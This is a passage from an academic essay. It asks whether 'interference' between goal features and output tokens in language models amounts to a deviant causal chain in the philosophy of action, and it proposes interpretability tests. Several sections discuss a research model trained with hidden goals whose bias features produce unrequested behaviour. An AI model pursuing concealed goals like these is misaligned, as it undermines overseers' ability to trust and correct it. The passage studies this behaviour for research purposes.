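2. **Measure its total effect.** Replace its activation with the value it has in a similar text with a different goal. Record the change in the gap between the logit of the matching token and that of its closest rival.
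3. **Block the trained route.** Make the same replacement while holding all later features and attention patterns at their original values. Any remaining change is the feature's direct effect on the logits.
4. **Remove only the direct virtual weight.** Let the rest of the model run normally, but subtract the feature's direct contribution from the token's logit. If the model rescales its final activations, keep the scale fixed.
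5. **Vary the evidence.** Keep the goal the same, but change the text so that the output would help to achieve it, make no difference or do harm.
6. **Find out whether the direct connection is useful.** Measure its helpfulness, the average amount by which it lowers the loss, on text in which the goal is active.
7. **Repeat the test.** Use natural inputs with ordinary activations, then models trained from other random seeds.

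In the earlier two-output example, if the goal is active but there is no evidence for the matching token, removing the direct weight would lower that token's probability from 0.55 to 0.43, while blocking the trained route would change nothing.

The table gives the expected result for each route. A useful direct connection is also a trained route, but it has its own column because in several steps its results look like those of interference.

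| Step | Trained route through later features | Useful direct connection | Direct interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold later features fixed | Most of the effect disappears | The effect remains | The effect remains |
| Remove the direct weight | Most of the effect remains | The effect disappears | The effect disappears |
| Turn the evidence against the output | The push usually weakens or reverses | The push stays about the same | The push stays about the same |
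| Measure the effect on the loss | The route lowers the loss | The connection lowers the loss | The connection raises the loss or makes no difference |
| Retrain from another seed | A similar route usually appears | A similar connection usually appears | The connection may disappear or change sign |

A researcher needs to both block the trained route and remove the direct weight, because thresholds in later features can keep the effects of the two routes from adding up to the total effect. Even with both tests, interference that switches on a later feature would look like a trained route, because holding later features fixed blocks it too. To detect this interference, the researcher would have to remove the connection between the goal feature and that later feature and check whether the connection is useful.

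The comparison between seeds is only supporting evidence, because correlations in the data can give different networks the same interference, as Stevinson and colleagues found. The researcher would also have to find the corresponding goal feature in each model, and the models may not divide their features the same way.

### How much of the test researchers have carried out

In studies of planned words and hidden goals, researchers have found candidate goal features and measured their total effects. Hanna and Ameisen also came close to blocking the trained route, because they considered an explanation based on overlap. The direction of the "accountant" feature might lie close to the token direction for "an". If another mechanism raised the logits of both "a" and "an", this overlap alone could select the correct article.

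To test this, they changed the planning features again while freezing the models' other features. Setting the planning features to zero now hurt performance less than before, and multiplying them made performance worse about as often as better. They concluded that direct effects could not explain the result and that the features promoting "a" or "an" were important. When they steered the models with the planning features, the models often produced the planned word but rarely the article.

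This is the most direct evidence so far about the route from a goal feature to an output that serves the goal, and in this case it favours a route through later features. But some direct effect remained, and Hanna and Ameisen did not determine whether the connections that produced it were useful or accidental. Freezing the other features would also have blocked any interference that acted through them.

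Ma and Rui isolated a different path in Gemma-3-27B, from the last word of the first line through selected attention heads to the line break. They ran the original prompt with only the last word's activations replaced and saved the heads' outputs at the line break. Then they inserted those outputs into a run of the unmodified prompt. With five heads, this produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, close to the 63% from replacing all the activations at the line break. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model uses the representation at the line break in ordinary generation, or whether it affects the output only when researchers insert it.

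Researchers have varied the evidence only in a limited way. The hidden-goal model's bias features combined with poetry features to produce the extra poem and with law features to produce the advice to call 9-1-1, so their effects depended on context. But Lindsey and colleagues did not keep the goal fixed while changing whether an output would serve it. They observed the bias features in ordinary conversations at their natural strength, which completes part of the last step.

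No known study has removed only the direct virtual weight from a goal feature to a matching token, measured whether such a connection is harmful, or compared it across training seeds.

### Split features and incomplete graphs

The test assumes that a researcher can change the whole goal feature and nothing else, but extraction methods may divide one feature into several. In the Qwen-3 models, for example, separate features represent the vowel and the final consonant of a rhyme. Five more features in the hidden-goal model seemed related to the biases, and these were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations. If a researcher changed only one part of a goal feature, the effects of the remaining parts could look like a separate route.

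The model may also compensate when researchers remove a goal feature, which could make the measured effect much smaller than the feature's normal contribution. Ivanov and colleagues cite a study of refusals in Gemma2-2B-Instruct in which backup features became active when others were suppressed, and researchers had to remove 2,538 features to change the behaviour.

An extracted feature can also mix a goal with the word that expresses it. Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as relevant to planning if it was active at the end of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or responded to that word in at least five of its ten strongest examples. This criterion works for testing whether "accountant" leads to "an". But using it to test whether a goal feature promotes "accountant" by accident would be circular, since the search would have selected some features because they promote that token.

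A convincing label only partly protects against such mistakes. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A researcher should therefore check that the model uses a direction before calling it a goal feature.

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The transcoder reproduces the model imperfectly, and the graphs represent the difference as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. If part of the trained route passes through an error node, the graph will understate that route and make the visible direct connection look more important than it is.

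The graphs also treat the model's attention patterns as fixed, so they can't show how a feature changes which earlier words the model attends to. In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "small", this hid an important interaction between the features for opposites and the features for "large". A goal feature could also act by directing attention to the evidence for an output, and the graphs would omit that part of the trained route.

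Graphs can contain false paths as well as omit real ones. The replacement model may reach the right output through steps that do not occur in the original, a problem that Lindsey and colleagues call mechanistic unfaithfulness. They check the graphs by intervening in the original model. They treat effects on the model's output as the most important check because, in their procedure, effects on features before a chosen layer agree with the graph automatically. They also remove weak connections to make a graph readable, which could hide an interference route that matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely.

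### Patches that activate a dormant path

An intervention can also create the effect that it appears to reveal. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction instead of all the activations in a component, and calls it an interpretability illusion.

The illusion combines two directions. One varies with the property the researcher is studying but has no effect on the output. The other could affect the output but normally doesn't vary with the property. Patching along a direction halfway between them uses information from the first to activate the second.

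For example, suppose a network has three hidden values, which are (*x*, 0, *x*) for an input *x*. Its output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, so the output is *x* and comes only from the third value. Now suppose that *x* is 1, and a researcher patches in activations from a run where *x* is 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two values. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had changed the input, but the change comes from the second value, which is zero in every ordinary run.

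Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. In their task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a bottle of milk, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". They used optimization to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) revisits these results and reports that patching along this direction reduced the difference between the two names' logits by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer did not reduce it (−8% on the same measure).

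Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these effects as facts about representations that are spread across many neurons. They also question the evidence from GPT-2, where the patches in MLP layers made the model switch to the expected name in at most 4.2% of cases, although it does the ordinary task correctly 91.6% of the time. They take this low rate as a failure to find any relevant structure.

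Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for the illusion can reject a sound direction. The test removes the part of a direction that has no effect on the next layer, then checks whether the patch still works. In the network with three hidden values, the third clearly carries the input to the output. But when they apply the test to its direction, the patch changes the output to only 1.8 instead of 5.

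That figure assumes the remaining part of the direction keeps its reduced length. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues did, would make the discrepancy larger. In this network, however, rescaling removes the discrepancy, because the patch then gives 5 again. For the illusory direction, the same calculation gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it. So the test does not single out the illusory direction either way, which supports the reply's broader point even though its remark about rescaling is wrong for this example.

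Makelov and colleagues do not reject patching in general. They think the illusion is less likely in the residual stream, where they found another direction for the order of the names and supported it with further experiments on the mechanism. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that patching this direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole state. It adds that a patch can activate a dormant path without making an unusually large change to the activations, so checking the size of the change is not enough.

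A researcher who relied on patching alone could mistake a dormant path for an interference route from a goal feature. Unlike a dormant path, an interference route carries some activity in ordinary runs. A researcher can calculate its direct contribution to a token's logit from natural activations, without patching. If that contribution is close to zero on natural inputs but a patch produces a large effect, the patch has probably activated another path.

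## Philosophical accounts of causation in the right way, applied to interference

Suppose a researcher ran the full test on a goal feature and found that overlap alone had changed an output to one that matched the goal. Calling this a deviant causal chain would still require an account of what a normal chain is. Causal theorists of action have proposed several such accounts, all meant to rule out the climber's case without ruling out ordinary actions.

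The two-output example gives two cases for comparing these accounts. In both, token A matches the goal and its logit starts 0.3 below token B's, but the model outputs A. In the interference case, the goal is active without any evidence that A would serve it, and overlap adds 0.5 to A's logit. In the trained case, the goal and the evidence are both present, there is no overlap, and the trained route adds 2 to A's logit. If interference is a kind of deviance, a good account should count only the trained case as causation in the right way.

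The philosophers who developed these accounts were writing about people, so the verdicts below about features and weights are extrapolations. These verdicts also treat the goal feature as an intention, and whether it is one remains an open question.

### Immediate causation

Fright comes between the climber's want and the movement of his hand, so one way to rule out his case is to require that nothing come between them. In 1984, the philosopher Myles Brand required an intention to be the proximate cause of the bodily process that leads to the movement. Yashin explains that one event is the proximate cause of another if it produces the other without any event in between. Brand means an intention to act now, not a plan for later, and John Searle draws a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele's version requires the forming of the intention to be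 the proximate cause of the action itself.

Keil (2007), in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, objects that Brand's condition is too strict. There is normally some gap between an intention and a movement, and Brand would have to specify what must not happen in that gap. Keil also cites a doubt about whether an "immediate" cause makes any more sense than the "next" point on a line.

That doubt is weaker for a neural network, because the steps it takes to compute its output can be counted. The interference route takes one step, in which the readout along A's direction picks up the goal feature. The trained route takes at least two, because the goal and the evidence must first activate a later feature, which then raises A's logit. If the account allows nothing between the goal and the output, it admits the interference case and excludes the trained case, which is the opposite of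 what it should do. If it requires only the start of the chain to be immediate, as Brand's version does, it admits both.

The account fails here because interference skips a link in the normal chain, whereas the climber's nerves add one. It does exclude interference that first triggers a later feature, but for a reason that would also exclude the trained route.

Mele also considers cases that differ in when the nervousness strikes. As Keil describes them, it may come before the brain sends any signal to the muscles, while the signal is on its way, or after the fingers have begun to move. Mele imagines agents whose motor systems shut down whenever anything interferes with normal guidance. Such agents could not drop a partner out of nervousness, but Mele leaves open whether human beings are built this way. Language models are not built this way, since a logit is the sum of all contributions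 that reach it by any route.

### Sensitivity

The climber's hand would presumably have opened in the same way if he had intended to let the rope out slowly. Sensitivity accounts rule out his case because they require behaviour to vary with the intention. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, discusses several versions. Christopher Peacocke's requires a one-to-one relation between what the agent intends and what the agent does. John Bishop's requires that the behaviour would have differed to match a sufficiently wide range of different intentions. Markus Schlosser's requires the content of the intention to explain the behaviour.

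A one-to-one relation between intention and movement is too much to expect of people. Shepherd repeats Scott Sehon's example of a baseball pitcher who intends to move his arm at 70 miles an hour and succeeds. He might have moved it at the same speed if he had intended 69 or 71, but the movement is still intentional.

The interference route does better than the pitcher when only the strength of the goal varies. Each extra unit of the goal feature's activation adds exactly 0.1 to A's logit, and the output changes from B to A when the activation passes 3. The trained route responds less evenly because it has a threshold. But these philosophers are concerned with the content of a goal rather than its strength.

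To vary the content, suppose the model could have any of ten goals. Each has its own matching token, which starts 0.3 behind its rival, and the directions are random in a layer with 100 dimensions. At an activation of 5, a goal puts its token ahead only if their overlap is more than 0.06, which would be true for about 27% of goals. The chance that all ten goals would produce their matching tokens is about two in a million, so random interference fails Bishop's test.

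Interference could pass the test if the training data had produced a positive overlap between every goal and its own target, like the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" in the networks that recorded words. The output would then change with the goal across the whole range, even where there was no evidence for any of the tokens.

Shepherd does not think failing Bishop's test is decisive. He imagines an agent who can carry out one plan in many circumstances but could not carry out any slightly different plan. The agent's position is precarious, but the agent still seems able to exercise control. On this view, even if other goals would not have produced their own tokens, the push from this goal may or may not be deviant.

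Some versions also require the behaviour to vary with the circumstances. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the climber fails this condition because the climber would not have released the rope differently if the rope had been stickier. The condition separates the two routes because, with the goal active, adding the evidence changes the trained route's contribution from 0 to 2, while the interference route contributes 0.5 with or without it.

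A case from Erasmus Mayr shows why it matters what a researcher varies. One man can wiggle his ears, but only in a single way, so his ability is either on or off. Another man can't wiggle his ears, but on one occasion his intention makes them wiggle by a deviant route. In both cases the ears would have stayed still without the intention, and their movement doesn't depend on the intention in any finer way that would distinguish the two men. Choosing between two tokens is similarly on or off. Turning off the goal changes the output from A to B in both the interference case and the trained case, so a researcher who varied only the goal would find no difference between them.

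Shepherd replies to Mayr that the two men differ across a wider range of circumstances, because the second man presumably couldn't repeat his success. But this changes the question from how behaviour varies with the intention to how reliably the intention succeeds.

### Sustained causation and guidance

The accounts so far concentrate on how behaviour begins. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that this focus is mistaken. On his account, an action is purposive behaviour, and it differs from a mere movement because the agent guides it while it is happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes a later formulation by Kieran Setiya, in which the agent's desire "not only causes but continues to guide behaviour towards its object". The climber's desire causes his hand to open but does not guide the movement.

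Continuing to cause something is a weaker condition than continuing to guide it. Yashin lists Kent Bach among the philosophers who require that the intention keep causing the movement throughout. A goal feature can easily meet this condition through interference if it stays active while the model writes the whole letter of complaint.

The push from the overlap does not meet Setiya's condition, because it never corrects anything. Suppose the model faces the same choice between A and B at ten points in the letter, and the evidence favours A at only one of them. With the overlap, the model outputs A at all ten, whereas with the trained route alone it outputs A only where the evidence favours it. Guidance requires a process that can make a correction when the situation calls for one, even if it doesn't make one on every occasion.

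A guidance account can also exclude routes that training built. For example, the hidden-goal model's habit of mentioning chocolate would fail the guidance test if it did not change with the recipe. The account therefore sorts routes by whether they adjust, not by whether they came from training or interference.

It is also unclear whether the route or the whole system has to do the guiding. A language model reads its own earlier output as it continues. If interference put "refund" in the middle of an address, later computation might detect the mistake and prompt a correction. The system would then be guiding the letter, even though the connection that produced the word was not, much as a driver can steer back on course after a pothole jolts the car.

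A further problem for causal theorists is that they can't use guidance as an unexplained term. Keil makes this objection to Searle, who requires the content of an intention to remain effective throughout the action. Keil points out that in a shooting, nothing can keep the intention effective once the bullet has left the gun. If Searle means only that the agent keeps control of the consequences, he has assumed what the theory set out to explain.

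One can define guidance in the network without mentioning control, as the change in A's logit when the evidence changes and the goal stays the same. This change is 2 for the trained route and 0 for the interference route. But this definition makes guidance a form of sensitivity to circumstances, so someone who thinks guidance involves more than that will not accept the measurement as an analysis of it.

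### Appeals to the mechanism

Another approach is to leave the details to the relevant science. Alvin Goldman argued in 1970 that a full account of how wants and beliefs lead to action would need extensive information about the nervous system, and that it was unfair to expect philosophers to supply it. Keil replies that classifying a chain of events as deviant is a separate task from finding what is physically unusual about it, and that neurophysiologists can't begin the second task until someone has done the first.

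David Armstrong tried to fill the gap with an analogy to computers. A disorganized computer might reach a result by a path other than its standard computing practices, and people's internal mechanisms can malfunction in the same way. Keil answers that nothing malfunctions in the climber's practical reasoning.

The interference case also involves no malfunction, because the network multiplies and adds exactly as it does in the trained case. A researcher can trace the computation to show which route the goal feature took to affect the output, but needs a separate standard to call that route wrong.

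The philosopher Wayne Wu describes the mechanism in psychological terms. As Shepherd presents Wu's account, an agent faces many possible targets and responses and has to pair one target with one response. The agent exercises control when an intention produces this pairing by directing attention appropriately. Shepherd objects that "appropriately" hides the original problem, since attention can also go wrong. A goal feature that changes the choice from B to A by overlap also biases a selection, and describing it this way does not show whether the bias is appropriate.

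Chen (2025), in *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?*, argues that motor representations do not provide a better safeguard, even though they specify a movement in fine detail and monitor it as it unfolds. In Chen's example, John intends to kneel and propose marriage, but stress gives him cramps that lower him onto one knee. Although the cramps produce the movement, it matches what he intended at every level of detail and is so smooth that his motor representation registers no disruption.

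Any component that checked a model's output only against its goal would have the same problem. In the interference case the output matches the goal, so the check would detect no error. Chen suggests that intentions bias actions rather than cause them. That would not exclude interference, because adding a constant to a logit is literally a bias.

### Function

These appeals to the mechanism lack a standard for how it should work, and function accounts take one from history. A malformed heart still has the function of pumping blood, even if it can't pump, because earlier hearts survived by pumping. A mechanism can therefore have a right way of working that differs from how it actually works.

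Berent Enç applied this idea to action in his 2003 book *How We Act*, which Bishop reviews under the same title. For Enç, an intention causes matching behaviour non-deviantly if the mechanism works "in the way it is supposed to", which for natural agents means fulfilling the function for which natural selection favoured it. Enç also states this as a condition on each link in the chain. If an intention causes a movement through some link, the fact that the link leads to the movement must explain why the intention causes the link. The climber's case fails this condition because the fact that nervousness loosens the grip doesn't explain why his thoughts make him nervous.

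Taken literally, the condition on links doesn't apply to the interference case, because there is no intermediate feature. It can be applied if A's logit counts as a link, since the goal raises the logit and the higher logit produces A. In the trained case, training kept the connection to the logit because producing A there improved the predictions, so the condition holds. In the interference case, the goal raises the logit only because of the overlap, so the condition fails.

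Roloff (2022), in *A Teleofunctionalist Solution to the Problem of Deviant Causal Chains of Actions*, develops a similar account from Ruth Millikan's work. In Millikan's theory, a thing's proper function is an effect that its predecessors had and that helps explain why the thing exists. A Normal explanation (with a capital N) describes how the function was typically performed when it succeeded, even if success was rare. The function of a desire is to bring about what it represents. Roloff adds that an event is an action only if a desire and a belief cause it in accordance with a Normal explanation. The climber's desire achieves its result, but not in the way that earlier desires typically achieved theirs.

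An interference weight that never helped would lack such a history. Roloff says his account relies on the assumption that mental states are products of natural selection rather than by-products, whereas an interference weight is a by-product of training.

Constructive interference may have the right history, because training can keep an overlap that improves predictions. But a connection can have a function and still produce a result in an abnormal way. Roloff suggests that a Normal explanation of an action would very probably mention a true belief about how to satisfy the desire. In the two-output example, the evidence roughly corresponds to this belief, and the interference case lacks that evidence. So even an overlap with the right history might not produce A in the right way on this occasion.

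Millikan's definition covers things that are copied from one another, such as genes, and things that such copies produce, such as hearts. Training repeatedly adjusts the same connection and does not spread copies of it through a population. Applying the account to training would therefore require extending it to accept repeated adjustment as a kind of selection.

### Loss as a stand-in for function

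If training does count, the loss-based definition of interference could also serve as an imperfect test of function. Under this test, a connection has a function if and only if it lowers the average loss. The test fails to match function in two ways.

The test measures what a connection does now, but the connection's function depends on what it did during training. Suppose two connections do the same job, so the network works equally well if either one is missing. Removing just one leaves the loss unchanged, so that connection has no function by this test, even if it helped for most of training. A better test would use copies of the model saved during training to see whether the connection was lowering the loss while it grew.

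Enç's nervous actor raises a related difficulty. The actor intends to appear nervous, and this intention makes him nervous, so he appears nervous by accident. On later nights he relies on the effect, and he then makes himself appear nervous intentionally. Enç concludes that the same causal structure can be deviant or not, depending on how the system is supposed to work. Bishop is not convinced that this rules out structural accounts, partly because appearing nervous is still not a basic action on the later nights. Similarly, an accidental overlap in a network might turn out to help after some other part of the network had changed. Training might then preserve the overlap, and the weight would acquire a function without changing its size.

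The test also averages over many occasions. Suppose that A is the correct token whenever the goal and the evidence are both present, and B is correct when the goal is present without the evidence. With the evidence, adding the overlap of 0.1 raises A's probability from 0.85 to 0.90 and lowers the loss by about 0.063. Without the evidence, it lowers B's probability from 0.57 to 0.45 and raises the loss by about 0.244. If the evidence is present on a fraction *q* of the occasions when the goal is active, the connection lowers the average loss when

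0.063*q* > 0.244(1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above about 0.8. At 90%, the connection improves the predictions on average. At 50%, it makes them worse.

Yet when the evidence is absent, the goal feature has the same activation in both settings, the overlap adds the same 0.5, and the model wrongly outputs A. By the loss test, the connection has a function at 90% but not at 50%, so the result depends on how often the evidence was present on other occasions. A function theorist can accept this, because function depends on history. But the climber seemed to lack control because of what happened on the rope that day. The loss test classifies the connection, so the particular occasion needs a separate judgement.

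### Reliability

Reliability accounts also consider more than a single occasion, but they don't require any particular history. Jesús Aguilar's 2012 version requires the mechanism that produces an action to be reliable, and he measures reliability by how likely the mechanism is to satisfy a given goal. Yashin prefers this approach to the others because it applies to machines through which people act, as well as to bodies.

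Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control*, describes Frankie, a terrible batter who shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run and hits one. To measure Frankie's control, Shepherd keeps the intention fixed and varies the circumstances slightly. If the ball came in a little faster or an inch higher, for example, Frankie would almost always miss. A darts player who hits the bullseye on 11 throws in 100, and lands within an inch of it on 46, has a measurable degree of control.

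In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd turns this into a definition of non-deviant causation with three conditions. The behaviour must match the plan about as closely as is normal for the agent in similar circumstances. The causal pathways that produce the behaviour must lead to that degree of match often enough. The plan must be among the behaviour's causes. Shepherd identifies the relevant circumstances by starting from the actual situation, including the agent's condition at that moment, and working out how it could have varied.

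If the agent's condition includes the network's weights, the overlap between the goal and A is fixed, because retraining from another seed would produce a different model rather than put this one in a different circumstance. The interference route then produces A every time the goal is active, there is no evidence, and A is 0.3 behind.

One of Shepherd's examples supports this result. An angel balances so precariously on the head of a pin that any movement will make it fall. It intends to fall, its intention produces a random movement, and it falls. Shepherd accepts that the fall is non-deviant, because in this situation the angel's plan is easy to carry out. If Shepherd is right, a push that always produces the matching token is also non-deviant, even if it is crude.

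The result changes if the other active features can vary. Suppose each has a random direction in 100 dimensions and an activation of 1. Two such features typically shift the gap between A and B by about 0.2, and the model outputs A about 84% of the time. Fifty typically shift it by about 1, and the model outputs A about 58% of the time. But with fifty, it would output A 38% of the time even without the goal, so the success rate alone overstates what the goal contributes.

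A low success rate does not by itself make the successes deviant. Shepherd considers an agent who succeeds only 4% of the time, through the same causal pathway that leads to the failures. He counts both the successes and the failures as non-deviant, though the successes involve some luck. A model that samples from its probabilities is similar. In the interference case, the same computation leads to output A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time, so Shepherd's account gives no reason to treat the A outputs as deviant.

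The result also depends on what counts as success. If the goal is to output A, the interference route usually succeeds. If the goal is to output A where A would help to get the refund, every A without evidence is a failure. Sehon criticizes Aguilar's account on related grounds, arguing that the word "reliable" brings in a purpose that the causal theory was supposed to explain. Shepherd responds that his own account keeps the agent's plan fixed and measures how often the agent carries it out. A person's plan often has fairly clear content, but a researcher would have to decide whether a goal feature represents a word, an outcome, or a word in its proper place, and that choice could determine the result.

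### The verdicts compared

The table applies each account to the two cases.

| Account | Interference case | Trained case | What the verdict on interference depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate causation | Admits | Excludes if no step may come between; otherwise admits | Almost nothing, since the route has only one step |
| Sensitivity to the goal's content | Usually excludes | Admits if other goals have similar routes | Whether each goal overlaps with its own target |
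| Sensitivity to circumstances | Excludes | Admits | Whether the evidence is among the things that vary |
| Sustained causation | Admits | Admits | How long the goal feature stays active |
| Guidance | Excludes | Admits | Whether the route or the whole system must adjust |
| Function | Excludes if the connection never helped | Admits | The connection's history, and whether missing evidence makes its effect abnormal |
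| Reliability | Admits or excludes | Admits | Which circumstances count as similar, and what counts as success |

Accounts based on sensitivity to circumstances or on guidance exclude interference because it does not respond to the evidence. Accounts based on function exclude it because the connection served no purpose in training. A connection can meet one of these requirements without the other. For example, a fixed habit that training rewarded has the right history but does not adjust to the evidence. An accidental connection could also happen to reach a later feature that combines it with evidence, so that its effect adjusts even though it lacks the right history. The case for calling interference deviant is strongest when the connection fails both requirements.

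### Davidson's doubt

The disagreement among these accounts would not have surprised Davidson. He thought that a list of conditions strict enough to exclude every wrong causal chain would be a law that an intentional action always follows when those conditions hold. Such a law wouldn't need to mention causes. In his view, we speak of causes when we lack detailed and accurate laws, and he called this talk "a cloak for ignorance". He also believed that no strict laws connect mental states with physical events, so the full list of conditions could not exist.

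This argument does not transfer directly to a neural network. Strict rules determine every logit from the weights and the input, and the two-output example gives those rules in full. But they describe activations and overlaps, not intentions, whereas a law of the kind Davidson had in mind would have to specify when a goal leads to an output in a way that makes the output intentional.

Keil defends Davidson's pessimism with a different argument. He writes that nature "knows no right or wrong ways to bring things about". He compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine. Pharmacologists can trace each effect, but an effect counts as a side effect only because nobody wanted it. Likewise, the difference between a signal and interference depends on a standard. Networks have an advantage over the climber's case because the loss provides a standard. However, the loss measures how well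 the model predicts text, not whether an output came about in the way its goal required.

An agent's plan does not provide a complete standard either, because it leaves some details unspecified. Keil compares plans to novels. Flaubert never says whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact about whether she does, as there would be for a real person. Events can likewise fill in a plan's missing details in unwelcome ways without contradicting the plan.

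Keil thinks that people can specify the details their intention left open only afterwards, when they say "I didn't mean to do it like that". On his account, a causal chain is deviant if it departs from the course of events that would have matched this more specific statement of the intention. The statement is not arbitrary, because the agent's state of mind beforehand settled what the agent would have said if someone had described the complication in advance. This account doesn't help the causal theorist, because a judgement made after the action can't be among its causes.

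Unlike Davidson, Keil thinks basic deviance is easier to handle than the case of the pigs. If Mele is right that something identifiable goes wrong in the climber's motor system, science might be able to describe it. Interference resembles basic deviance, and researchers can already describe it physically, as a direct connection that does not help the model. Whether that description captures what goes wrong would still depend on a judgement like the one people make about their own actions. A researcher could ask the model afterwards whether it meant to write "refund", but interference could also affect its answer, which is another output.

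## Objections to treating interference as causal deviance

### Whether there is an intention to deviate from

The climber could have intended to hold on, but nobody has established that a language model intends anything by writing "refund". If the model has no intentions, no causal chain inside it can deviate from what it intended.

Keshet (2026) takes the sceptical side in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. He relies on intentionality in the philosophical sense of being about something, which applies to beliefs as well as intentions. A state has intrinsic intentionality if it is about something for the system that has it, and derived intentionality if people supply its meaning from outside. For example, someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if the yard is empty, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only faulty, because its reading means something only to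 the people who use it.

Keshet groups language models with the thermometer. The models learn statistical patterns in text, compute probabilities and sample from them, and in his view nothing in this process commits a model to its output. If he is right, a goal feature is about a refund only because researchers interpret it that way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds no strong evidence of real agency in these systems. It considers a proposal, based on Millikan's theory, that a model's words have meaning because they exploit a mapping between its internal states and the world. Even if this proposal is right, the words could be about refunds without the model intending anything by them.

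Keshet's main target is moral responsibility, which requires an agent who can endorse an act and answer for it. Deviance requires less, since Davidson's climber needs only a want and a belief. But if nothing in a model has intrinsic meaning, the model has no wants or beliefs either. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, would reject that inference. Keshet replies that causal organization is not enough without meaning for the system itself, which functionalists deny. He also says that sampling plays no part in training. This is true when a model learns to predict existing text, but in reinforcement learning the model generates outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

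Other researchers study behaviour rather than inner meaning. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that highly capable models are coherent enough that we can predict their behaviour well by attributing beliefs to them. It acknowledges that a sceptic could accept this and still deny that the models have beliefs.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that researchers can test. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if guaranteeing the outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were sure to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. In the behavioural version, a researcher guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. An agent trained on a video game in which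 the coin was always at the end of the level kept running to the end when researchers put the coin right in front of it, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin.

Ward and colleagues tested the definition of intention on GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the definition, it had intended the user to get medical help. In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made it clearer to the model what the text was, or may have shifted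 its balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

The definition doesn't distinguish the two routes in the complaint letter example. Suppose the shop has already paid, and telling the model this turns its goal feature off. A's logit loses the 0.5 that came from the overlap in the interference case, or the 2 that came from the trained route in the trained case, and in both cases the output changes from A to B. The model passes the test for intention both times, because the test covers only which outcomes the behaviour depends on, not how the behaviour comes about.

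Ward and colleagues discuss one deviant case. Louis is driving to kill his uncle when he becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. They explain that Louis did not intend this because he did not know who the pedestrian was. That explanation doesn't help with the climber, who knows whom he is holding. Their definition takes a decision as given and determines which outcomes the agent intended by it, whereas the puzzle about the climber is whether he made a decision at all. In their model of a chat, the system's message always counts as its decision, whatever produced it.

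The behavioural definition provably agrees with one based on the agent's own beliefs and preferences if the agent makes the best choice under every change to its environment and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. A model that writes "refund" where the word would ruin the claim fails this condition. Testing many changes to the environment could therefore expose interference, but a badly trained route could make the same mistakes.

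The objection succeeds against the literal claim that interference produces deviant actions, at least until someone shows that models have intentions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls it highly controversial whether even frontier models have intentions, and mentions the option of searching inside them for close functional analogues. The objection still allows the weaker claim that, if a goal feature is such an analogue, an output it causes through overlap could be an analogue of a deviant action.

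### Interference in every output

When features share dimensions, almost every readout includes some interference. If interference were enough to make an output deviant, almost every output a model produces would be deviant.

One reply is to count interference as deviant only when it changes the output. This would exclude the harmful connection from "IN" to "utions" in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, since other paths outweigh it. The interference must also start from the goal feature, and the output must match the goal. These two conditions matter when the choice between outputs A and B is very close. Suppose A leads by only 0.01 while 100 unrelated features are active at strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions. Each typically shifts the gap between A and B by about 0.022, so about a third of them push towards A by more than 0.01. Removing any one of these would change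 the output to B, but none of them makes the output deviant, because none starts from the goal feature.

The reply is harder to defend when both routes from the goal push in the same direction. In the table, A's logit starts 0.3 below B's, and the model outputs the token with the higher logit.

| Case | Trained route adds | Interference adds | A's final lead | Output without interference | Output without trained route |
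|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference decides | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | B | A |
| Trained route decides | 2 | 0.02 | 1.72 | A | B |
| Both are needed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | B | B |
| Either is enough | 2 | 0.5 | 2.2 | A | A |

When either route alone is enough to produce output A, a case philosophers call overdetermination, removing the interference changes nothing, so the reply ignores it. But removing only the trained route changes nothing either, so by the same test neither route caused A, even though turning off the goal feature would change the output to B.

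A researcher could address this problem by adapting an idea from Ward and colleagues. In another of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would have been enough. They therefore look for a smallest set of outcomes that together account for her choice. The researcher would look for a smallest set of contributions whose removal changes the output. When either route alone is enough, that set contains both, so both count as causes of A.

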